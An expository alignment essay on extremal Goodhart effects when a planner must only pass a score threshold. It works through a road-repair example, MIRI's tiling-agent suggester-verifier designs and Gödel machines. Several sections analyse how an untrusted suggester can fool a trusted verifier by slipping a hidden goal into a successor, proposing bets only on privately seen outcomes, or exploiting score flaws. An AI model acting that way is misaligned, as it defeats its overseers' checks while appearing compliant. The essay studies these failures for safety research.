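# Extremal Goodhart effects when a strong search must only pass a threshold

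## Scores, thresholds and searchers: the ideas needed

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. In extremal Goodhart, it breaks down because selecting on a score leads to unusual cases, where the score no longer tracks what its designers meant it to measure. A natural remedy is to accept any plan that reaches a fixed score instead of requiring the highest-scoring one. How much this helps depends a good deal on how the search picks among the plans that qualify.

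Suppose a city lets an automated planner run its road repairs. A plan's score is the number of kilometres it resurfaces in a month, and the planner may carry out any plan for which it has a valid proof that the score is at least 20. The score doesn't account for ambulance access. One plan resurfaces 21 kilometres in night shifts spread across the city. Another resurfaces 21 kilometres by closing every road to the hospital for the whole month. The planner has a valid proof for each plan, so it may carry out either.

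The designers' rule is stated in terms of a formal score, U, which is an expected score when a plan's results are uncertain. The intended value, V, is how good the plan is by the standard the designers meant to capture. The error is X = U − V. If the residents would rate the night-shift plan at 18 and the hospital plan at −40, the errors are 3 and 61, since both plans score 21. The threshold t is 20. The passing set contains every plan with U ≥ t or, if the rule requires a proof, every plan for which U ≥ t is provable. The base distribution is the spread of plans before any selection on the score; here it might be the schedules that the city's engineers would normally draw up. In the designs that matter most below, an untrusted suggester searches for the plan and the proof, and a trusted verifier checks the proof.

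The letters follow *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where X stands for noise added to the true goal. Here X is U minus V, whether or not that difference is noise, so the equation holds by definition. Specifying how X is distributed, or supposing that it is independent of V, adds a real assumption. Thomas and Kwa (2023) study sums of this kind in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* and concede that the world may be better described as containing pairs (U, V), with X a somewhat artificial construction. A reader objected in the comments that the error does not behave like independent noise at all in the cases people worry about. The road plans illustrate this objection, since the second plan's effect on the hospital makes X large and also makes V low.

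### Four ways for a score to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. Its basic model of optimization uses a threshold. A regulator who cannot act on the goal directly permits every state whose measured value is at least some constant. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which MIRI illustrates with height and basketball skill.

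In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. The best basketball player is 1.91 metres tall, and a random person of 2.13 metres would probably not play as well. In *extremal* Goodhart, worlds with an extreme score differ from the ordinary worlds in which people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, was so tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with other goals makes high scores coincide with what it wants, as when people who hope to play professionally lie about their height.

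*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes whether the regressional kind belongs on the list. It argues that a seven-foot basketball player is still better on average than a six-foot one, so height is an imperfect guide throughout the range and does not get worse at the top. The objection has force where errors are well behaved, but Thomas and Kwa classify as regressional a case in which very hard selection on U brings no gain in V, so regressional effects are not always mild.

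The same critic at first thought the adversarial category too broad to be very useful, but now considers it a good one to have, though still extremely broad compared with the others and worth dividing further. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already marked it as the least clear of the four, and that failures among several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That seems right for an untrusted suggester. If it has goals of its own, it does its damage by finding plans that were already in the passing set and on which U and V diverge.

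### Two senses of "extremal"

Manheim and Garrabrant attribute extremal failure to a relation that was fitted to ordinary cases and does not hold in unusual ones. This can happen in two ways, the first of which is that the fitted relation is too simple. Suppose the score for resurfacing k kilometres in a month is k, but congestion makes the true value k − 0.02k². In a city that has never resurfaced more than 5 kilometres in a month, the error has never exceeded half a point, so an analyst could reasonably leave out the squared term. At 20 kilometres the error is 8 points, and at 60 it is 72, so the month's work does more harm than good.

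Alternatively, the relation itself may change. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, which changes the link between measured wind and damage at that point. In their formula, V equals U plus one term when U is at most some value a, and U plus a different term when U is above a. Good data from below a do not reveal this change. A strong overall correlation does not rule it out either because, as MIRI points out, naturally occurring cases with a very large U may be so few that V can be small in all of them without noticeably affecting the correlation.

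The word "extremal" is ambiguous, even in the 2018 paper. Manheim and Garrabrant first describe selection that pushes states into a region where old relationships no longer hold. The definition itself refers to worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value, and their formula has the relationship change at a particular score. The two descriptions agree only if a high score is the only way a plan can be unusual.

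The hospital plan shows that a plan can be extreme without having an extreme score. It scores 21, which the city's engineers might reach themselves in a good month, but no engineer would have drawn up its pattern of closures. A plan that scores 400 by spraying a millimetre of tar over every street in the region is extreme in the usual sense. Capping scores at 30 would exclude the tar plan but not the hospital plan.

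Two comments under Thomas and Kwa's post suggest that a score can mislead without being extreme. One says that smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a fair sign of happy people, but would mean nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. Such a world need not hold a record number of smiles. The other describes a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which people care about several features of the world, every improvement uses limited resources, and an optimizer given only some of the features sacrifices the rest. The commenter thought this result followed almost directly from the assumption that each gain requires a loss elsewhere, and thought that assumption does not hold in general in the real world. But it holds often enough to matter, and a trade-off between what a score counts and what it omits can occur at any score.

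For thresholds the second sense is the more important. A modest t removes the pressure towards record scores. It places no limit on how strange a plan may be in the respects that U leaves out. (It places no ceiling on U either, so the tar plan passes too.)

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing to describe how people choose when they cannot compute the best option. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he described a chooser who forms an aspiration about how good an option to expect, searches, and takes the first option that meets that aspiration.

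That rule combines a standard with a way of choosing among the options that meet it, but writing on AI tends to keep only the standard. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an AI whose job is to paint one car pink. If its utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, the AI still has a reason to go to absurd lengths, because it can always raise its probability of success, for example from 0.999 to 0.9999. Capping the utility therefore does not produce mild behaviour. If the AI may instead carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, mild policies become acceptable, but extreme ones remain so. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.99999999 also meets the threshold, and a policy in which the AI rewrites itself as a maximizer probably does too.

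Here, a satisficing criterion is a rule that accepts any plan whose score reaches t. Predicting which plan will be chosen also requires a selection rule. Simon's chooser takes the first acceptable option it finds. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens conditional on U being at least t, and notes that this could model a satisficer that takes acceptable actions at random. A suggester might instead pick the passing plan that takes the least effort, the one that scores highest, or the one that best serves some end of its own. The quantilizer, a proposed agent that draws at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, specifies both the standard and the selection rule.

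### What a checked proof establishes

Requiring a proof removes one worry, that a plan's score is lower than the suggester claims. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, which a small trusted program called the kernel checks. Its reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean can check the proof, but not whether the theorem states what its writer intended.

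The developers also distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and they treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these they recommend a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem down without a proof, and the untrusted party submits a version with one. The tool checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In its strictest mode it also runs the proof through several independently written kernels. Even then, the result can be trusted only if the logic is sound, the tool and the sandbox in which it builds the proof work, and no single bug affects all the kernels at once. The trusted statement of the theorem must also be free of human error and not presented misleadingly.

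For the road planner, the theorem is that a given plan has U ≥ 20. V does not appear in the theorem, so even the strictest check puts no bound on X. The theorem also depends on the designers' assumptions about the world. If their axioms give asphalt half its real setting time, a plan with a valid proof can still leave the roads unfinished.

### Heavy tails, light tails and KL divergence

The damage the error does depends on how often very large errors occur. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(sx) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity with x for every s > 0. Otherwise X is light-tailed.

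Human height behaves like a light-tailed quantity. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, puts the tallest man on record at 272 centimetres and the shortest at 57, a ratio of 4.8. The populations of American towns and cities are heavy-tailed, and the largest is at least 150,000 times the smallest. A value known to exceed a high threshold is more likely to be well above it if the distribution is heavy-tailed. Thomas and Kwa note that in a normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. If the probability of exceeding x instead falls as 1/x², 64 percent of the values above 4 are also above 5.

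U is a sum, and sums of heavy-tailed quantities also behave differently from sums of light-tailed ones. If two men have a combined height of four metres, most likely both are tall. But if two American cities had a combined population of over eight million at the 2000 census, one was New York and the other could be almost any city. When a sum of heavy-tailed parts is large, usually a single part is extreme, so a plan's high U may consist almost entirely of X.

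A quantity with a finite maximum cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, and many scores in working systems have such a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

The remaining tool measures how far a way of choosing plans departs from the base distribution. Let Q(x) be the probability of plan x under the base distribution and P(x) its probability under the new way of choosing. The KL divergence is

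D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

with the sum running over all plans. In words: draw plans from P, note how many times likelier each is under P than under Q, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and infinite if P ever picks something that Q rules out. Developers of language models often penalize it in training, to keep a model close to the one they started from.

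Suppose that a tenth of the engineers' usual schedules reach 20 kilometres. A planner that draws at random from that tenth, in the usual proportions, makes each passing schedule ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its divergence from that distribution is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. A suggester that always returns one particular plan, which has a probability of one in a billion under the base distribution, has a divergence of about 20.7 nats. Both meet the same threshold and may return a plan that scores 21. We can't conclude from the larger divergence that the suggester's plan is bad, because an excellent new way of laying asphalt would also be far from anything the engineers usually draw up.

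## What the tiling-agent criteria prove and what they leave to the suggester

The road planner, with its checked proofs, is a toy version of a design that researchers at MIRI worked out for AI systems that rewrite their own code. They called such systems tiling agents because each agent approves a successor much like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) drafted criteria for when an agent may approve a successor. A year later, Fallenstein and Soares expressed the split between suggester and verifier in a compact form in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

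### Why these agents use proofs

If a system rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a fatal flaw, the chance of avoiding one throughout is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some such risk at every step. Proofs avoid this because, if the axioms are true, every theorem that follows from them is also true, so the thousandth rewrite is as safe as the first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose proofs for this reason, but said they did not hope for absolute safety, since a proof is only as strong as its axioms. They also expected early self-modification to take place inside a computer chip, whose behaviour is regular enough for logic to describe.

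They did not think that a realistic AI would look like this. They made a comparison with chess, where someone who can describe a perfect player with unlimited computing power is still far from building a chess computer, but someone who can't is confused about the game. A commenter on the draft was unconvinced, and thought there were so many unrelated models of a future AI that work on any one was very unlikely to matter.

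A successor may well be cleverer than its parent, so the parent can't check the successor's plans one by one in advance. It has to reason in general terms about every action the successor might take. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this requirement the Vingean principle. One way to meet it is to inspect the successor's code and show that it never acts without a proof that the action is good.

But the parent must then get from "the successor will have a proof" to "the action will be good". No consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can make that step in general about its own proofs. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. The simplest workaround gives each successor a weaker theory than its parent's, so an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound theories in which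 each proves that the next is sound for a restricted class of statements. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a principle of the form "if provable, then true" in a working theorem prover, assuming that a certain very large infinity exists.

### From observation to action

Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that makes a single observation, o, and takes a single action, a. The action includes the internal state the agent leaves itself in, so rewriting its own code is an action like any other. A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking a after observing o. EU serves as the formal score U and contains nearly everything the agent assumes about its surroundings. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, which lets it prove theorems about EU without having to calculate it.

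The designers also supply a fallback policy, which assigns a default action to every observation. The agent then works as follows.

1. It observes o.
2. The suggester, a program that takes o as its input, returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof. The proof must establish the target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)), in a fixed theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
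3. The verifier checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the proof is invalid, or the suggester returned an error, the agent takes the fallback action.

This is a meliorizing criterion, since it compares a plan with what the agent would otherwise do. Its threshold depends on the observation. If the road planner falls back on the engineers' usual schedule, which covers 5 kilometres in most months and 2 in months of heavy snow, a plan for 3 kilometres passes only in the snowy months.

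Fallenstein and Soares argue that such an agent never does worse than its fallback policy, because it takes either the fallback action or an action that the theory proves scores at least as well. Anyone who believes the theory's theorems must therefore believe that the agent scores at least as well as the fallback. The argument does not depend on the suggester's honesty or competence, since an incompetent or hostile suggester can at worst leave the agent with the fallback's score.

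The argument is sound, but it is about EU. Fallenstein and Soares go a little further when they connect it with a phrase of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback is supposed to take care of the second half of the phrase, because a policy of doing nothing is "at least unlikely to destroy the world". The suggester is supposed to take care of the first. Yet a plan does not inherit the harmlessness of doing nothing by scoring as well as doing nothing. Write f for the fallback action. Since V = U − X for both actions,

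V(a) − V(f) = [U(a) − U(f)] − [X(a) − X(f)].

A valid proof shows that the first bracket is at least zero, but it puts no limit on the second. For example, the plan that closes every road to the hospital has a score of 21 and an error of 61. If a month without repairs has a score of 0 and an error of 0, the first bracket is 21 and the second is 61, so the plan leaves the city 40 points worse off than doing nothing would.

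With "do nothing" as the fallback, the passing set is very large, because it contains every plan that provably scores at least as well as doing nothing. A plan that digs up the hospital road and resurfaces nothing scores 0, the same as doing nothing, so it passes. Designers could exclude this plan by requiring a strictly higher score, but the suggester could then add a metre of fresh asphalt and pass. A better fallback raises the threshold and excludes more plans, but it still excludes them for low U, not for high X.

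Requiring a proof also rules out plans, and it isn't obvious that these are the right ones to rule out. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about physical surroundings, though it is a natural one for reasoning about source code. A search for provable plans may therefore favour those whose effects are easy to derive over those whose effects are good. For example, it might favour closing a road over diverting traffic because it is easier to prove things about a closed road.

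None of this is a mistake in the proof, since Fallenstein and Soares were writing about self-reference and took EU's utility function and world model as given. Kumar (2017), who worked with Fallenstein on the theorem prover, thought proofs about AI were premature because the specifications were still unclear, but that formal methods could already help with reflective reasoning, the study of how one system may rely on a more powerful one.

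The guarantee itself can also fail if the theory proves something false. Suppose an agent wants to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or leave its code unchanged and face the same choice again. If it trusts its future reasoning completely, it can argue that next time it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting still leads to a press. Waiting therefore looks as good as pressing, and the agent waits. The same argument applies at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that reasons in plain ZFC from completing the argument, so that agent presses the button.

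### What a parent must prove about its successor

Suppose now that action a installs a successor of the same design, with a suggester, a theory and a fallback policy of its own. The parent needs a proof of the target theorem for a. Fallenstein and Soares obtain one from a chain of inequalities, in which o′ stands for whatever the successor observes next and EU′ for the score from that point on:

EU(o, a) = breakdown term + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, successor's action)

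≥ breakdown term + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, successor's fallback)

≥ EU(o, parent's fallback).

The breakdown term covers the possibility that the successor never gets to observe and act in the normal way. To get from the first line to the second, the parent repeats, inside its own theory, the argument that a suggester-verifier agent does at least as well as its fallback. This works only if the parent trusts the successor's proofs, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises. The last step is an assumption about the world, namely that the new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one, even after allowing for breakdowns.

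The successor's suggester does not appear in the chain. The parent needs information about the successor's verifier, theory, fallback and score, but the suggester can be any program. Each generation's untrusted suggester may therefore choose the next generation's suggester, which is also untrusted.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, proved the same result for an agent inside a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. The agent is one node, A, and it can program another node to act as its successor. The target theorem becomes

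E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := fallback(o))],

where do(A := a) means fixing the agent's action at a and letting the rest of the graph respond. (Soares describes the theorem in words as requiring more utility than the fallback, but the formula requires only as much.) The parent has to prove that the successor really has the suggester-verifier form, that its theory is sound and that its fallback is good enough. In the simplest version it must also prove that the act of installing the successor works with certainty.

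No physical machine could prove that, since cosmic rays, faulty parts or other agents might interfere. Soares therefore gives a second version, in which the new fallback must do at least as well as the old one after the parent has allowed for failed installations. Suppose the old fallback scores 0.50, and the new one scores 0.60 if the installation works and 0.10 if it fails. If 5 percent of installations fail, the average is 0.575 and the parent may go ahead. If 25 percent fail, the average is 0.475 and it may not. Soares offers Botworld, a simulated grid of programmable robots, as an environment where some agents can prove all this about some of their actions. But the allowance for failure concerns accidents, and the parent measures even those by U, so if U leaves out ambulances, the omission carries over even when the installation is flawless.

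### When trusting the verifier is enough

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started from a simpler criterion. An agent may act only if it has proved that the action will either achieve its goal, G, or lead to nothing important happening. A parent agent may build a successor if it can show that every action the successor takes will meet this condition, and that nothing happens if the successor takes no action.

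The tiling-agent work also discusses splitting the agent into an untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier. This works in ordinary logic, which is monotonic: adding premises never takes away a conclusion. The suggester may have a great deal of information that the verifier lacks, but none of it can overturn a theorem that the verifier has correctly checked. At worst the suggester withholds a good proof and nothing happens, so the designers need to trust only the verifier.

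With probabilities, new evidence can lower an expected value as easily as raise it, so an action that is acceptable given the verifier's information may be unacceptable given the suggester's. Yudkowsky concluded in the discussion of the draft that separating the verifier from the suggester won't work for agents that judge actions by expected utility.

Four cases from the draft show how a plan can pass and still be a bad choice. They can be sorted by whether the problem would remain if the designers could replace the formal score with the intended value itself. If the problem would disappear, the score was wrong, and the case is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Otherwise, the verifier lacked relevant knowledge or the criterion required too little.

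### The added goal

An untrusted suggester may slip an extra goal into a successor. Suppose the parent's goal, G, is that the city's main roads are in good repair by the end of the month, and the extra goal, B, is that a particular contractor gets all the work. The suggester proposes a successor that acts only when it can prove that an action achieves both G and B. Any such action achieves G, so there is a short proof that the successor satisfies the parent's criterion. From then on, the city's planner pursues B as well as G.

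If G covered everything the designers cared about, this would do no harm, because a plan that achieved G would be satisfactory with or without B. B does harm only through something that G omits, such as the city's budget, so the fault is a wrong score. The hospital plan has the same kind of fault, except that here the omission is inside a successor and can affect every plan the successor makes.

The failure has a different cause if G is only a threshold on a correct score. Suppose G means "at least 20 points of real value", and the best plan is worth 35. A successor that also pursues B may choose a plan worth 21. The designers then lose 14 points even though the score is accurate, because the criterion did not require the planner to deliver them.

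### The coin bet

Suppose an agent accepts any bet with an expected payout of at least $20. Someone offers it a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails. Before the toss, the expected payout is $30 (the draft's figure of $25 is a misprint), so the agent should accept. But suppose the suggester can see how the coin landed, the verifier can't, and the suggester proposes the bet only when it landed tails. The verifier calculates an expected payout of $30, which is correct given its information, but the agent gets $10 every time.

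The fault here is hidden information. The formal score measures dollars, which are what the designers want, so changing how they score dollars would not help. The verifier has too little evidence to estimate the dollars well. One could still call the case adversarial Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's broad sense, since the estimate of $30 stops being reliable once an adversary decides when to use it.

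The verifier could do better by treating the proposal itself as evidence. Let p be the probability that the suggester is of the hostile kind, and suppose that an honest suggester would propose the bet however the coin had landed. Given that a proposal has arrived, the expected payout is

(30 − 25p) / (1 − p/2),

which falls from $30 when p is 0 to $10 when p is 1. It drops below the $20 threshold once p is greater than two thirds. So the verifier can make a sensible decision, but only by forming a view of how far to trust the suggester. Avoiding that was the point of the split.

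Yudkowsky and Herreshoff restore the parent's trust in its successor by requiring the agent to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. This is a serious limitation, because such an agent has no use for prior probabilities, and their formalism doesn't include them. In their abstract, they call the extension to probability "very crude".

Fallenstein and Soares avoid the difficulty by giving their suggester only the observation o that appears in the target theorem, so it has no private evidence. It may do far more thinking than the verifier, but this does not change EU(o, a), which is a fixed mathematical quantity. If the designers gave the suggester a camera that the verifier couldn't use, the coin problem would return. The same would happen in Soares's version, because its expectation is conditional on o and on fixing the action, but not on the suggester having proposed that action.

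### The mixture

A satisficing agent has a threshold of 2 × 10^15 units of utility, and it finds an action certain to yield 10^16. It does not have to take that action. It may instead choose at random, with a 30 percent chance of taking it, a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 10 percent chance of destroying 10^16 units. The expected utility is

0.3 × 10^16 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^15,

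which meets the threshold exactly.

The criterion in this example is too weak, even though every score is correct and nobody has hidden anything. The agent could have taken a guaranteed gain of five times the threshold, but the criterion also allowed it to choose a mixture with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Whether it would ever choose such a mixture depends on its selection rule.

A higher threshold helps to some extent. With a threshold of 9 × 10^15, an agent that mixes the good action with the destructive one can choose the destructive one with a probability of at most 5 percent. But to set the threshold that high, the designers must know roughly what the best available plan is worth. If they guess too high, no plan passes, and if they guess too low, the agent can waste the difference or gamble with it.

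### The asteroid

A meliorizing agent is less exposed to this because, once it has adopted the action worth 10^16, it rejects the mixture, which is worth only a fifth as much. It is more vulnerable earlier, before it has adopted a good plan. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent that must save humanity from an asteroid and does nothing by default. The first plan it finds would save 1,000 people immediately and then shut the agent down. The agent carries out this plan because it is better than doing nothing, and so gives up the chance to save billions.

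Again the score is right but the criterion is too weak. Saving 1,000 people is better than saving nobody, and replacing U with V would change nothing. The agent compared the plan with doing nothing, when it should have compared it with what it might have found by searching longer.

### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had already proposed a criterion that makes that comparison. A Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a program that searches for rewrites of the machine's own code and for proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that switching now has higher utility than continuing as it is. Continuing includes searching for better rewrites, so each proof covers all the alternatives the machine might have found later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite it accepts is globally optimal, meaning that waiting for another would have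 been worth less. A relaxed version accepts a rewrite if switching is at least as good as waiting. Under either version, a plan to save 1,000 people and shut down would have to be worth at least as much as searching further.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true of the machine's hardware and surroundings, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. The optimality is also relative to the utility function, U. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain pair of input bits is 11. If the designers meant 11 to indicate a finished road repair, a rewrite that fed 11s into the input could be globally optimal even if no one repaired a road. Requiring more utility fixes a criterion that was too weak, but it also makes the machine search harder for rewrites that exploit errors in U.

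Requiring a proof of strict improvement also has a practical drawback. Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to continue as one. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than this fallback, the machine has to prove an upper bound on how well it would do by continuing. But its theory can't prove its own consistency. If the theory were inconsistent, a suggester that stumbled on the inconsistency could get any policy past the verifier, and by luck that policy might be the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than its fallback.

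That seems too sweeping. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest reward, but the machine's initial program begins with a long preparatory phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing, because even the luckiest continuation can only press the lever later, and the delay loses reward. The difficulty is more serious when the machine doesn't already know the best result it could achieve, as is probably the case with an asteroid on its way to Earth.

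The choice of fallback is therefore a compromise. Proofs are comparatively easy to find if the fallback is "do nothing", but they establish little. If the fallback is "keep searching", a proof would establish a great deal about U, but such a proof may not exist.

### What the researchers concluded

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected satisficing as too weak and thought exact maximization impossible for an agent with limited computing power. They were more hopeful about meliorizing, which at least gives an agent a reason to replace a poor plan with a better one, but they considered it unfinished and called Schmidhuber's rule for swapping plans underspecified. The asteroid example suggests one gap, since what a meliorizing agent achieves there depends on which plan it happens to find first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open what basic criterion a self-modifying agent should use when it reasons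 with probabilities.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to that question without using proofs of each action. It takes up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. If an agent chooses its whole policy in one step, and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and has the same expected utility.

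Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a successor it can't predict. Their second theorem covers agents that choose one action at a time. It assumes that an agent's separate decisions do not lock one another into a poor overall policy, and they think the proof relies too heavily on this assumption. In both theorems the agent keeps its original utility function, including any omissions in it. Demski and colleagues treat the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI's decisions as a separate application of the theory, perhaps more important than an AI's trust in its successors. They don't expect the theorems to offer practical advice on either for a long time.

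## Why the choice among passing plans decides the outcome

The selection rule determines which of the plans that meet the tiling-agent criteria actually runs. In the suggester-verifier design, the suggester can use any selection rule, and a valid proof doesn't show which one it used. The outcome can depend heavily on this rule, as a small example shows.

### A million plans

Suppose the road planner can draw up 1,000,000 different plans, and 10,000 of them provably reach the threshold. Of these, 9,900 are sound and have an intended value of +10. The other 100 pass only because of a flaw in the score, and have an intended value of −100. If the planner picks a passing plan at random, the average value is

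0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9.

If the search uses a rule that always favours the flawed plans, the value is −100. The verifier accepts the plan and the proof is valid whichever rule the search uses.

A much weaker preference for flawed plans is enough to do harm. If p is the probability of picking a flawed plan, the average value is 10 − 110p, which reaches zero when p is 1/11, or about 9 percent. A rule that makes each flawed plan ten times as likely as each sound one has a negative average. Such a rule can arise without malice. If flawed plans happen to use fewer resources or have shorter proofs, a planner that favors either trait will pick flawed plans more often than chance would.

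Even the random draw, which averages 8.9, is risky when repeated. A city that uses it every month for 100 months has a 63 percent chance of running at least one flawed plan. That may be tolerable if the city can recover from an outcome of −100, but not if the damage is permanent.

Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the flaw inflates scores so much that all 100 flawed plans still pass a higher threshold, but only 900 of the sound plans do. A tenth of the passing plans are now flawed, and a random draw averages −1.

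### What a stronger search adds

In the original example, one plan in 10,000 is flawed. Engineers who draw up 50 plans at random have a 0.5 percent chance of coming across a flawed one. A planner that draws up 50,000 has a 99.3 percent chance.

Whether this matters again depends on the selection rule. The table compares two planners. One picks at random among the passing plans it has found, and the other picks a flawed passing plan whenever it has found one.

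| Passing plans found | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average value, random pick | Average value, flawed plan preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.9 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 8.9 | −59.7 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 8.9 | −99.3 |

Searching harder doesn't change the average outcome if the search picks at random among the passing plans it finds, but if it favors flawed plans, it does harm on average once it has found ten passing plans. Making flawed plans rarer protects the city only against weak searches. If just one of the 10,000 passing plans were flawed, most searches would miss it, but an exhaustive search would find it. A search that can reason about the score could use the fact that U ignores ambulances to construct a flawed plan directly.

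### Is the danger just past the threshold?

It is natural to picture the danger as lying just past the threshold, since a search that only has to pass can stop as soon as it has done enough. This is accurate for a search that minimizes cost subject to U ≥ t. If each kilometre of resurfacing costs money, a plan for 23 kilometres can't be the cheapest passing plan, because the planner could drop three of them, save money and still pass. The cheapest plan therefore scores exactly 20, or slightly more if the crews have to finish whole streets. (The exception is a threshold so low that the cheapest plan of all already passes.)

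In engineering, *Reliability Based Design Optimization with Equality Constraints* (2007) warns that optimization without regard to uncertainty usually pushes a design to the limits of its constraints, leaving little or no room for errors in modelling or manufacture. Even a tiny error can then cause a large violation. *Robust linear Optimization*, a guide from the optimization software maker MOSEK, describes tests on 94 planning problems from a standard collection. In 13 of them, changing the uncertain data by 0.01 percent could make the optimal solution violate a constraint by 50 percent or more. This can happen when a constraint applies to a small difference between large quantities. If a factory must keep a surplus of 2 tonnes, and it makes 10,002 tonnes and uses 10,000, a 0.01 percent shortfall in production removes half the surplus.

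A margin of safety is the obvious remedy and may sacrifice little optimality, but it works only if it is large enough. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, found that on problems from the same collection, solutions designed to withstand such errors were almost optimal. If the city asked for 22 kilometres when it needs 20, the margin would cover errors of up to 2, but the hospital plan has an error of 61.

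The gap between U and V need not be largest at the boundary, either. In the congestion example, resurfacing k kilometres scores k but is worth k − 0.02k². With a threshold of 20, the cheapest passing plan is worth 12, close to the maximum of 12.5 at 25 kilometres. Beyond 25 kilometres, the error grows faster than the score, so each further kilometre reduces the plan's worth. A planner that maximizes its score might resurface 60 kilometres, which is worth −12.

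A suggester with a goal of its own may propose a plan with any passing score. Suppose its goal is to enrich a particular contractor. If the city pays the contractor by the kilometre, the suggester will propose a plan that scores far above the threshold. If the contractor earns more on other jobs, the suggester will propose a plan that barely passes. If the contractor owns a toll road beside the hospital, the suggester will propose closing the free roads there, and the plan could score anything from 20 up.

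The need for a proof can also push a lazy search away from the boundary. To prove that a plan for 20.1 kilometres will cover at least 20, the suggester has to account for almost every possible delay, while crude estimates are enough for a plan of 40 kilometres. A suggester that looks for the shortest proof may therefore propose far more work than the city asked for.

### Extremes in what the score leaves out

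Like the hospital plan, a plan near the threshold can be extreme in other respects. Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that for most goals people might write down for an AI, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of solutions and looks bizarre to the people who wrote the goal. For instance, an AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces would make each face as small as possible to fit in more. Yudkowsky credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the general point that optimizing some aspects of a solution tends to set the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

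The argument depends on the assumptions that a powerful optimizer won't automatically aim for what people meant and that human values are too complex to write down in full. If those values were simple, designers could put all of them in the score, and the highest-scoring solution would be the best one.

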